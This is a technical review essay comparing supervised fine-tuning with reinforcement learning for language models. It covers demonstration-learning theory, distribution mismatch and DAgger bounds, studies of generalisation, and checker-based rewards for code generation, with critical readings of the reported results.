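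Ignoring unlikely tokens can hurt training when the model finds most of the reference answer unlikely. Li and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with a loss that amounts to DFT and with SFT that skips every token whose probability is below 0.2. On mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the reference tokens an average probability of 0.81 before training, ordinary SFT reached 22.67%, the DFT-like loss 36.51% and the skipping rule 38.16%. On medical questions, where the average probability was near 0.5, the ordinary and DFT-like losses performed about equally. Ordinary SFT did best on puzzles that the model had probably never been trained on, where the average probability was near 0.01. Wu and colleagues saw the same reversal on factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

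An unlikely token in a reference may be an arbitrary choice of words or a fact that the model lacks, and its probability doesn't distinguish the two. *GFT* (2026) scales down only the tokens below a confidence threshold, but it has the same problem because some of those tokens may be valid but unfamiliar. A sound and complete checker accepts a valid rewording and rejects a mistake.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to isolating the value of such a check. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems and kept the roughly 140,000 with correct final answers. With ordinary SFT, the model scored 23.97% when trained on these solutions and 18.01% when trained on the reference solutions. With DFT, it scored 35.43% and 31.58%. The model's own checked solutions gave better results with both methods, but the comparison has two confounds. There were more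 of these solutions, and training on them also reduces the mismatch between the text a model learns from and the text it writes, which matters for separate reasons such as compounding errors.

### A simple grading rule and a complicated demonstrator

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what can be guaranteed for a learner that sees only demonstrations. The learner is shown one correct answer to each of $m$ questions and must then answer new questions about as well as the demonstrator. Nobody grades its answers. Such a guarantee needs some assumption about the world, and the paper compares two.

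The usual assumption is that the demonstrator belongs to a known, small set $\Pi$ of possible answer-writers. They propose to assume instead that the grading rule belongs to a small set $\mathcal{R}$, while the demonstrator may choose any correct answer. For mathematics, this requires a model of what makes a solution correct, rather than a model of how particular students write their solutions. They prove that when the demonstrator is always right, assuming a small $\mathcal{R}$ is strictly weaker than assuming a small $\Pi$, because a single grading rule is compatible with infinitely many writers.

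Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, works well when $\Pi$ is small, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\log|\Pi| / m$, but it can fail completely when $\mathcal{R}$ is small. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A strict rule accepts only 0, a lenient rule accepts both, and the strict rule is the true one. Every demonstration is then 0, which is consistent with both rules. A model that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others satisfies the lenient rule and has perfect likelihood on the training data. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot distinguish it from a model that always answers 0, even though 0 is correct under either rule.

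Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail even when the choice is restricted to models that spread their probability evenly over the answers a rule accepts. For example, suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to a question, a false rule accepts 10, and only the demonstrated answer is accepted by both. Maximum likelihood selects the false rule because its model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/11 under the true rule. The selected model is then right one time in ten.

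These are worst cases, and a pretrained network shown only zeros would surely keep outputting 0. The theorems show that likelihood alone does not guarantee success, which is a much weaker result than showing that SFT fails in practice.

Their own learner keeps a weight for each grading rule, starting at 1. For each question it does the following:

1. It gives the answer that the rules with the greatest total weight accept.
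2. It sees the demonstration and sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstration to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

The last step does not require the learner to know whether its answer was wrong. The total weight never grows, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, so doubling adds at most as much weight as the step removes. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total $|\mathcal{R}|$, so $M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many questions it answers.

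To reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new questions with probability $1 - \delta$, a version of this learner needs a number of demonstrations of order

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of valid answers per question does not appear in the formula. However, a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe them, so it would take too long to run on rules as complicated as a neural network.

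This learner uses only demonstrations, so the result counts against *cloning*, the attempt to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers, but not against learning from examples. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. A learner then needs no data to score perfectly, but if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data is enough to clone the demonstrator.

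Demonstrators also make mistakes, and the required number of demonstrations can then grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that a learner limited to one answer cannot avoid this in general. If demonstrators choose the better of two answers 52% of the time, finding out which one they favour takes thousands of examples. A learner that may submit both does not need to know, and allowing two or more answers brings the requirement back to order $1/\varepsilon$. Submitting both is useful only if something, such as a checker, can pick the right one afterwards.

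A checker also changes the original problem because it supplies the grading rule. The set $\mathcal{R}$ then has one member, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is zero and the learner needs no demonstrations to identify the rule. The learner still has to find an answer that the rule accepts. The theory doesn't count this work, although it is the whole difficulty in proving a hard theorem.

### Whether sampling can add information

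*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to the idea that reinforcement learning has an advantage here, and then tries to answer it. The paper studies learning from preferences, in which people compare pairs of outputs. A developer can use these comparisons in two ways. The *offline* way trains the model on them directly, for example with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. The *online* way first trains a reward model to predict the comparisons, then trains the language model on the reward model's scores for new outputs it writes.

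All the information in the online route comes from the same comparisons. Processing data cannot add information to it, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Fitting a reward model can therefore only lose information, and the model's own samples contribute no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes end at the same model if the reward models and the language models can express the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. They prove a similar result for SFT: one variant of a method that contrasts each demonstration with the model's own sample has exactly the SFT gradient on average, because the extra term averages to zero, as a constant baseline's does.

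In practice, online training still does better. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models to summarise texts. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons and optimiser. For the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model ranked best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from the online models won more often, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the amount of preference data varied. Nearly tripling the number of texts for online training added almost nothing, so the extra samples themselves probably don't explain the gap.

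Their explanation is a *generation-verification gap*. For many tasks, a rule that recognises a good output is simpler than a procedure that produces one. In their maze example, a learner can pick up the rule "reach the exit without crossing a wall" from a few good routes, while a policy needs the right direction at every square. If simpler rules take less data to learn, the reward model will be accurate sooner than a directly trained policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training searches all policies.

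Several experiments support this. Reward models much smaller than the language model chose among its summaries about as well as reward models of its size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if they removed this difference in difficulty, and they removed it in two ways.

The first experiment limited summaries to two words so that writing one would be barely harder than judging one. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one point. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since two-word summaries leave any method little room to improve.

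Then they kept the summaries long and scored them by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the output in the same order. A reward model can predict this score well only by storing the reference for each text, and a model that has stored the reference could write it out. Online training brought no improvement. This is the most telling result for the argument from many valid answers, because reinforcement learning had helped when the standard was a simple rule that many outputs could meet, and it stopped helping when the reward was similarity to a particular reference text.

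An outside checker weakens the objection considerably. In the preference setting, the reward model is learned from the training data, whereas the Lean compiler's verdicts depend on Lean's rules and library, which the demonstrations cover only in part. Sampling alone still creates no information, but each run of the checker on a sample can add some. The proof that both routes end at the same model no longer applies, because it requires a reward fitted to the same data. The developer also doesn't have to train a verifier, so the checker's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of examples.

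The advantage still has limits. Swamy and colleagues expect online training's lead to vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine the right output everywhere. A pass-or-fail verdict also carries little information when it is predictable. It carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and about a hundredth of a bit on average when the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A single reference output then gives the model far more information, even if much of it concerns arbitrary choices.

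## The argument from distribution mismatch

References settle arbitrary choices, but they also limit what a model practices. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens. In use, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Suppose a model translating the sentence about even integers names an assumption `h1` where the references have `ha`, or writes `EvenNumber` for `Even`. It must then finish a statement that begins differently from those in its SFT data. This difference between training and use is called *distribution mismatch*. Reinforcement learning avoids it because the model trains on its own outputs.

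A model can produce text that differs from its training examples without making a mistake. For example, the name `h1` is valid, unlike `EvenNumber`. The theory mostly concerns mistakes, which are easier to count.

### A 1% error rate over 200 steps

Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps and an output takes 200 steps, which might be tokens, lines of a proof or actions. The chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 82%.

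This calculation shows that long outputs are hard, but it contains no mismatch, because it assumes that the model errs at the same rate after a mistake as before. That gives two mistakes per output on average. Mismatch matters when one mistake makes others more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, the model predicts from its own previous item, so a mistake carries forward until another mistake reverses it. With a 1% error rate over 200 steps, the paper's formula gives 76 wrong items on average instead of two.

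The share of outputs with no mistakes is still 13%, however. If a checker rejects every output that contains a mistake, the extra 74 wrong items don't change the pass rate.

### Quadratic and linear bounds

The classical results come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, used a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. as test cases. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Suppose the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Then

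$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of leaving the expert's path, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other comes from the cost after leaving it, which can be 1 at every remaining step. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, the bound allows an extra cost of 4, although an error rate that stayed constant would give only 0.02 mistakes on average. In some problems the extra cost grows quadratically with $T$, so no better bound holds in general.

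Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a kart drifts towards the edge of the track, an expert can soon steer it back, so $u$ is small and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If it goes over a cliff and nobody can recover it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

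Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), obtains the necessary training data in four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data, and repeat from step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies the linear bound up to a constant. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the simplest version assumes unlimited runs in each round.

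DAgger also needs an expert who can give the right action in any situation. A checker only evaluates the finished output, so DAgger's linear guarantee does not carry over to reinforcement learning on a checker's reward. On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

### Why the quadratic cost may not arise

A model that writes an output in one pass cannot take back a token. Once it has written `EvenNumber` in a Lean statement, even a perfect expert could not continue the text so that it compiles, so practice at continuing from that point is useless. The model needs to avoid the first mistake, which it makes after a correct beginning. The references cover correct beginnings much better than they cover text that already contains a mistake.

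A single pass-or-fail verdict also limits the damage, because it counts at most one failure for the whole output instead of one per step. A model that leaves the path early is therefore penalized no more than one that leaves it late. If the demonstrator's outputs always pass, an SFT model fails with probability at most $T\varepsilon$, a bound that grows linearly with length. In the example with 200 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, that is at most 2%.

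Some formal outputs can recover from an odd beginning more easily than a Lean statement can. A proof can contain a useless step and still reach its goal, and a Python program can define a missing function further down. In these cases, the ability to continue from an odd beginning is useful.

The quadratic bound also depends on how one measures error. It takes the average error per step as given, whereas SFT minimises the log loss, which adds up over the whole output. If the demonstrator always gives the same output $y^*$, the model's chance of writing anything else satisfies

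$$1 - p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \le -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the SFT loss. A model with a loss of 0.02 on the whole output departs from the reference in at most 2% of outputs, whether the output has 20 tokens or 20,000. Even if every step after the departure costs 1, the expected extra cost is at most $0.02\,T$, which is linear in $T$.

The loss need not grow with length either. Joshi and colleagues discuss a maximum-likelihood guarantee in which the error after $m$ demonstrations is proportional to $\log|\Pi|/m$, where $\Pi$ is the set of possible answer-writers. The guarantee applies to whole answers, so the number of steps does not appear in it. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a longer output does not by itself enlarge $\Pi$.

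This guarantee requires $\Pi$ to include the demonstrator. If a small model imitates a much stronger one, or a person who knew something that the prompt omits, some loss remains at many tokens however much data there is, and it accumulates over a long output. The guarantee is also weaker when the demonstrator varies between valid answers. So imitation can still compound errors quadratically when the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrations, though it does not always do so.

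### When a model can repair its mistakes

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, where they can notice an error and try another approach. A mistake then makes the reasoning longer instead of making the whole task fail, so $u$ is small. A polished reference proof contains no mistakes and therefore no examples of recovering from one. SFT can teach recovery only if the demonstrations include it, and demonstrations that contain another model's reasoning may.

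*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) measured how much the chance to revise matters. The model received four playing cards and had to write an arithmetic expression worth 24 that used each card once. After each attempt, it could read a verifier's response and try again. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. This fits the view that on-policy training helps most when a model can act on its mistakes, though extra attempts also give it more chances to find an answer.

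The mismatch is larger for agents, which are models that act over many turns. An agent that edits a program changes the files it will read next, and it may receive compiler errors that a flawless demonstrator would never have seen. The problem is especially direct for the agent in *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After each turn, it loses its older context except for its most recent notes, query and search result. If it leaves a fact out of its notes, it has to work without that fact in later turns.

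Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on prompts that combined two questions, then tested it on prompts with up to 16. The reward compared the model's answers with known ones, so training required labels. The table gives the average number of questions answered correctly per prompt.

| Model | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, reinforcement learning on pairs of questions | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
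| Search-R1, reinforcement learning on single questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, no further training | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 |

MEM1 held up best on long prompts, although its success rate per question fell from 35% to 12%. Search-R1, another model trained by reinforcement learning, failed almost completely. On-policy training alone therefore does not ensure good performance on longer tasks. MEM1's short context and its training on combined questions probably account for much of the difference.

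The direct comparison with SFT used single questions. The agent answered 30.2% correctly after SFT on GPT-4o's transcripts and 40.5% after reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned model of the same size, with the same prompts and context deletion but no further training, answered 28.7% correctly. SFT added very little to that. However, the two training methods also used text from different models, so the gap between them could come from GPT-4o's transcripts as well as from imitation itself.

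### A new rule for the same game

The best-known evidence on this is the rest of Chu and colleagues' study, which tested whether training carries over to a changed task. Besides the card game, they used V-IRL, in which a model follows directions through real city streets. The model chose compass directions such as "north" in training and had to choose relative ones such as "left" in the test. Each task had a text version and one with images.

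They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the success rate for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, both measured under the new rule.

| Task | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
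| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The results were similar when the appearance of the inputs changed. Training on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT. Training on routes in New York raised the score in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 11.1% with SFT.

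SFT's losses here are more striking than reinforcement learning's gains. Reinforcement learning added less than ten points on three of the four tasks with a new rule, while SFT cut navigation accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%. Compounding error is a poor explanation for that fall, because accuracy was measured on single steps. More SFT removed an ability that the starting model had, which resembles the forgetting of older skills.

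### What the SFT model had learned

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. For Sokoban, they trained models on prompts that named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts used new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 98% with the old names to zero with the new ones.

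They then built a "fake" environment. Its prompt specified the new names, but its scoring program accepted only the old ones. The same model scored 93% there, so it could still solve the puzzle but kept using the names from training despite the instruction. Since the instructions had been identical in every training example, the model could reach a low loss without using them. Lin and colleagues call this explanation the *frozen-prompt* hypothesis.

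If they are right, varying the instructions during SFT should solve the problem. For Sokoban they replaced the four names with random words in each example, and for the card game they changed the values of the face cards. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, old names (%) | Sokoban, numbers (%) | Cards, faces worth 10 (%) | Cards, faces worth 5 (%) | Cards, faces worth 11, 12, 13 (%) |
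|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| The same, with varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| The same, with varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| Short SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the failures on Sokoban and the easier card rule, but barely helped with the rule in the last column, which Chu and colleagues used. That rule requires arithmetic with card values above 10, which the training games lacked, and models succeeded only with written reasoning. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures is therefore true of the renamed moves but not of the original card test.

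The comparison with reinforcement learning also has weaknesses. The Sokoban reward was 1 for choosing the same move as a reference solution, so it penalised other good moves, just as SFT does. The second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also did badly on that puzzle after reinforcement learning, reaching only 43% even with the old names. On the card game, where any correct expression earned full reward, the gap was smaller, and with five cards instead of four the Llama model did better after reinforcement learning (37%) than after the best SFT (23%). Still, SFT on good data can clearly carry over to new rules, contrary to the slogan "SFT memorizes".

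### Equal amounts of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on far more text per problem than SFT does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, sampling eight outputs per problem. The model's average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

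The outputs used for SFT came from two models, the larger Qwen3-14B and the model that GRPO had just trained. The smaller datasets had one correct output per problem. The larger ones had as many outputs as GRPO had used, with the same proportions of right and wrong answers.

| SFT dataset | Qwen3-14B's outputs | GRPO-trained model's outputs | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct output per problem, about 15,000 in all | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
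| As many outputs as GRPO used, about 138,000 in all | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger dataset, SFT on the GRPO-trained model's outputs matched reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues report that the best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but its lead of 0.6 points is too small to establish this, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO and the best mixture also effectively tied, scoring 42.5 and 42.6.

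To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, they repeated smaller datasets until the amount of training was about the same. Scores outside mathematics were lower than with the full set of distinct outputs, so the additional text contributed to the gain there.

These averages partly measure the form of the answer. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B output per problem, the model scored 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program usually found no answer in the expected format. After GRPO, the score was 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap between GRPO and SFT on one output per problem from the GRPO-trained model. On the other ten benchmarks, GRPO averages 44.7 and this SFT averages 43.2.

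### Variety, failures and the source of the text

A comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning usually changes several things at once. Besides distribution mismatch, which concerns whose outputs the model learns from, the two methods may differ in how varied the data are and in whether training uses failed attempts.

Reinforcement learning produces new outputs throughout training, whereas an SFT dataset often has only one per prompt. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in their data and found 138, many of them rare. The model trained on all the data used rare methods in 108 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 40 when they removed the outputs that used those methods before training. This shows that SFT passes on rare methods if the data contain them, though a count of methods is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

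They also prove, for a very small network, that reinforcement learning generalises to every correct method, while SFT succeeds only on those common enough in its data. The result depends on the network initially favouring none of the methods. A pretrained model already favours some, and maximising expected reward is biased towards those.

The choice of problems also affects how well SFT generalises. SFT on roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during GRPO gave better results outside mathematics than SFT on about 15,000 that included harder ones. GRPO makes a similar selection automatically, because a problem has no effect on training when all the sampled answers to it get the same reward. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap. Hou and colleagues summarise the paper's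 explanation as being that reinforcement learning implicitly gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty.

Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of rejected outputs, while SFT normally leaves them out of the training data. In Hou and colleagues' larger datasets, however, 98,641 of the 138,264 outputs had wrong answers, and SFT imitated them along with the correct ones. Outside mathematics, this gave better results than training on the 39,623 correct outputs alone, even when the model went through the correct ones three times. Hou and colleagues suggest that many wrong solutions contain correct steps. Their experiment shows that failed attempts contain useful text, but it does not test the benefit of lowering the probability of failed attempts, which a checker's verdict makes possible.

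With the number of outputs held equal, training on text from the GRPO-trained model gave 43.7, and training on text from the stronger Qwen3-14B gave 36.7. The mismatch argument predicts this, since the GRPO-trained model began as the same network as the learner and writes more like it. Wu and colleagues' result also supports the argument, because their model learned more from its own correct solutions than from reference solutions. But the learner doesn't always need text from a closely related model. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, and reached 86% on the card rule, where SFT on answers had failed.

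The Qwen3-8B model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on each task, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct outputs. Hou and colleagues' best single source was also a model trained with GRPO on the same problems. So in both studies, SFT matched reinforcement learning by copying a model that had already learned from a reward. A second developer can use such data instead of running reinforcement learning, but only after someone has run it to produce the data.

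## Evidence from program generation

Checks on model-written programs vary widely in strength, from a parser to a full test suite. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards by training the same two code models on each. Four of the rewards are based on syntax, static analysis, similarity to a reference solution and test results, respectively. The fifth, a format reward, is 1 if the response contains any code.

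The models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B, are diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order rather than from left to right. Both had already gone through SFT. During reinforcement learning, they generated ten programs of at most 256 tokens for each Python problem and were updated with a version of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a harder collection of contest problems.

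| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Static analysis | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |

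The paper describes a strict scoring rule, under which a problem counts as solved only if three sampled programs all pass every test. The 53.9% score on HumanEval doesn't fit that rule, because the benchmark has 164 problems and no whole number of them gives that percentage. It does match 265 of 492 samples, at three per problem, so the paper's scores are probably averages over the three samples.

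For DiffuCoder, static analysis did best on all three benchmarks. It beat tests by 13 points on HumanEval but by less than one point on the other two. For Dream-Coder, the rewards gave nearly the same results on HumanEval and MBPP, but on LiveCodeBench static analysis did about half as well as the format reward.

Ouyang and colleagues report no scores for the models before reinforcement learning, so their table compares the rewards but doesn't show whether any of them helped. The models trained with the format reward can serve as a rough baseline, because that reward came close to its maximum early in training. After that, the samples within most groups had equal rewards, and GRPO had little to learn from. If the DiffuCoder model trained with the format reward stayed near its starting point, static analysis added about 2 points on HumanEval, 4 on MBPP and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, while training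 on tests lowered the HumanEval score by 11 points.

The syntax result casts doubt even on this interpretation. Code that parses is also easy to produce, yet the run rewarded for syntax finished 13 points below the run rewarded for format on HumanEval. Either rewarding syntax did harm or repeated runs vary that much, and one run per reward is not enough to tell which.

The ranking of rewards also depended on the training problems, which Ouyang and colleagues divided into three sets by how often a model solves them. DiffuCoder's scores in the table match its runs on the hard set. With training on the medium set, mixtures of rewards did best, scoring 66.1 on MBPP and 16.2 on LiveCodeBench. With training on the easy set, similarity was the best single reward on HumanEval, but its score of 63.2 was lower than the format reward's score with training on the hard set.

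### Why a weak check can teach more than tests

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 0.5% of the time. Only about 5% of groups of ten programs then contain one that passes the tests, and the other groups give GRPO no training signal. If half of the model's programs are free of undefined names and similar faults, 99.8% of groups contain both programs that pass a check for those faults and programs that fail it.

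This weaker signal can still raise the success rate. If only clean programs can pass the tests, the 0.5% success rate is the product of the 50% of programs that are clean and the 1% of clean programs that are correct. Training on the weak check could make every program clean, which would double the success rate to 1% and give later training on tests twice as many successes to learn from. It can't raise the rate further, because the check doesn't distinguish clean programs that solve the task from those that don't.

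Another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues supports this explanation. They showed DiffuCoder parts of the reference solution during training, which made success more common, and kept tests as the reward. Revealing the first half of the solution raised the HumanEval score from 53.9 to 68.9. Revealing a random quarter raised it to 68.1 and raised the LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to 16.3. These scores are slightly better than those for static analysis without hints, so the rarity of success probably limited the original run more than any fault in the tests did. However, the hints require reference solutions, so this method loses the advantage of a label-free reward.

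Models that write from left to right may have less to gain from a weak check. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2027) classified the outputs of one such model, Qwen3-8B, before further training. On six benchmarks, 44.8% of its programs were correct, 32.7% ran but gave wrong answers, 14.5% crashed or ran out of time, and 8.0% had syntax errors. If every syntax error were fixed and the repaired programs were correct as often as the rest, the share of correct programs would rise only to 48.7%.

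That model could also write up to 16,384 tokens, including reasoning, while the diffusion models were limited to 256. Another complication is that the policy gradient requires the probability of a finished output, which trainers have to estimate for diffusion models because calculating it takes a lot of computation. Both kinds of model need rewards that vary within a group, but the ranking of the five rewards may not be the same for both.

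### What constrained decoding already guarantees

A model can produce valid syntax without being trained to. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a program finds the tokens at each step that could still lead to a grammatical output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. Every completed output then parses, so a syntax reward is useless in this setting because every sample receives it.

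The same applies to many output formats. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models with a reward from a validator for JSON, a common data format. A decoder can enforce much of what that validator checks.

Ordinary grammars don't cover everything a compiler checks, let alone what a program does. For example, `EvenNumber` is a grammatical name in Lean even though the library doesn't define it, and an app can compile but still show a blank page.

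*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) explains how constrained decoding can also make the meaning worse. The mask permits any token that can still lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to complete one. Suppose the model gives one permitted token a probability of 2%, another 1%, and forbidden tokens the remaining 97%. After rescaling, the first token has a probability of 67%. Suppose also that, without a mask, the model would reach a valid output 1% of the time after the first token and 90% of the time after the second. Then 98% of its valid outputs would begin with the second token, but with the mask it usually chooses the first.

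Tuccio and colleagues restrict the model's outputs to a grammar during reinforcement learning, so every sample is valid and the reward concerns only meaning. A frozen copy of the model computes the reward from how probable the output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output, which discourages generic outputs that lose information. On three tasks, including labelling names in news text, training improved results by an average of 9.8 points over constrained decoding that always takes the most probable permitted token. Training with either half of the reward alone could make the model worse than it was before training.

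This reward does not check correctness, and none of the three tasks involved programs. But the result does show that once syntax is guaranteed, a model still has to be taught to choose the valid output with the right meaning. For programs, tests measure this better than a parser or Pylint can.

### Partial credit from tests

Test-based rewards are less sparse when a program earns credit for each test it passes. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that with a pass-or-fail reward, Qwen3-8B could learn nothing from 60% to 70% of its groups of attempts. The paper's method gives each test a weight of $e^{-2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the share of the model's current attempts that pass it. A test that 10% of attempts pass counts about five times as much as one that 90% pass. The method also reduces the weight of tests with similar pass rates, so that many easy tests cannot outweigh a few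 hard ones. It combines this partial credit with the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

The share of uninformative groups fell below 25%. Average success was 1.3 points higher than with the pass-or-fail reward when the model had one attempt, and 3.1 points higher when it could revise its program over four turns. The weights matter, since using the unweighted share of tests passed as the only reward gave better results than pass-or-fail on three benchmarks and worse results on two.

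*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the plain version more thoroughly, changing only the reward and averaging the results over two benchmarks. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each output with the average of the others in its group. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single program, and pass@16 is the share of problems that at least one of 16 programs solves.

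| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests required | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all tests required | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| The same, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these runs, but it never clearly improved the final pass@1, and it lowered pass@16 every time. The reward signal was dense enough, since nearly half of the programs in informative groups earned an intermediate reward, but the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program can pass every test with a small input but be unable to pass the large ones, while a good algorithm with one small mistake may fail nearly every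 test. When no program in a group is correct, partial credit gives the highest reward to whichever one passes the most tests, and the resulting updates often cancel out.

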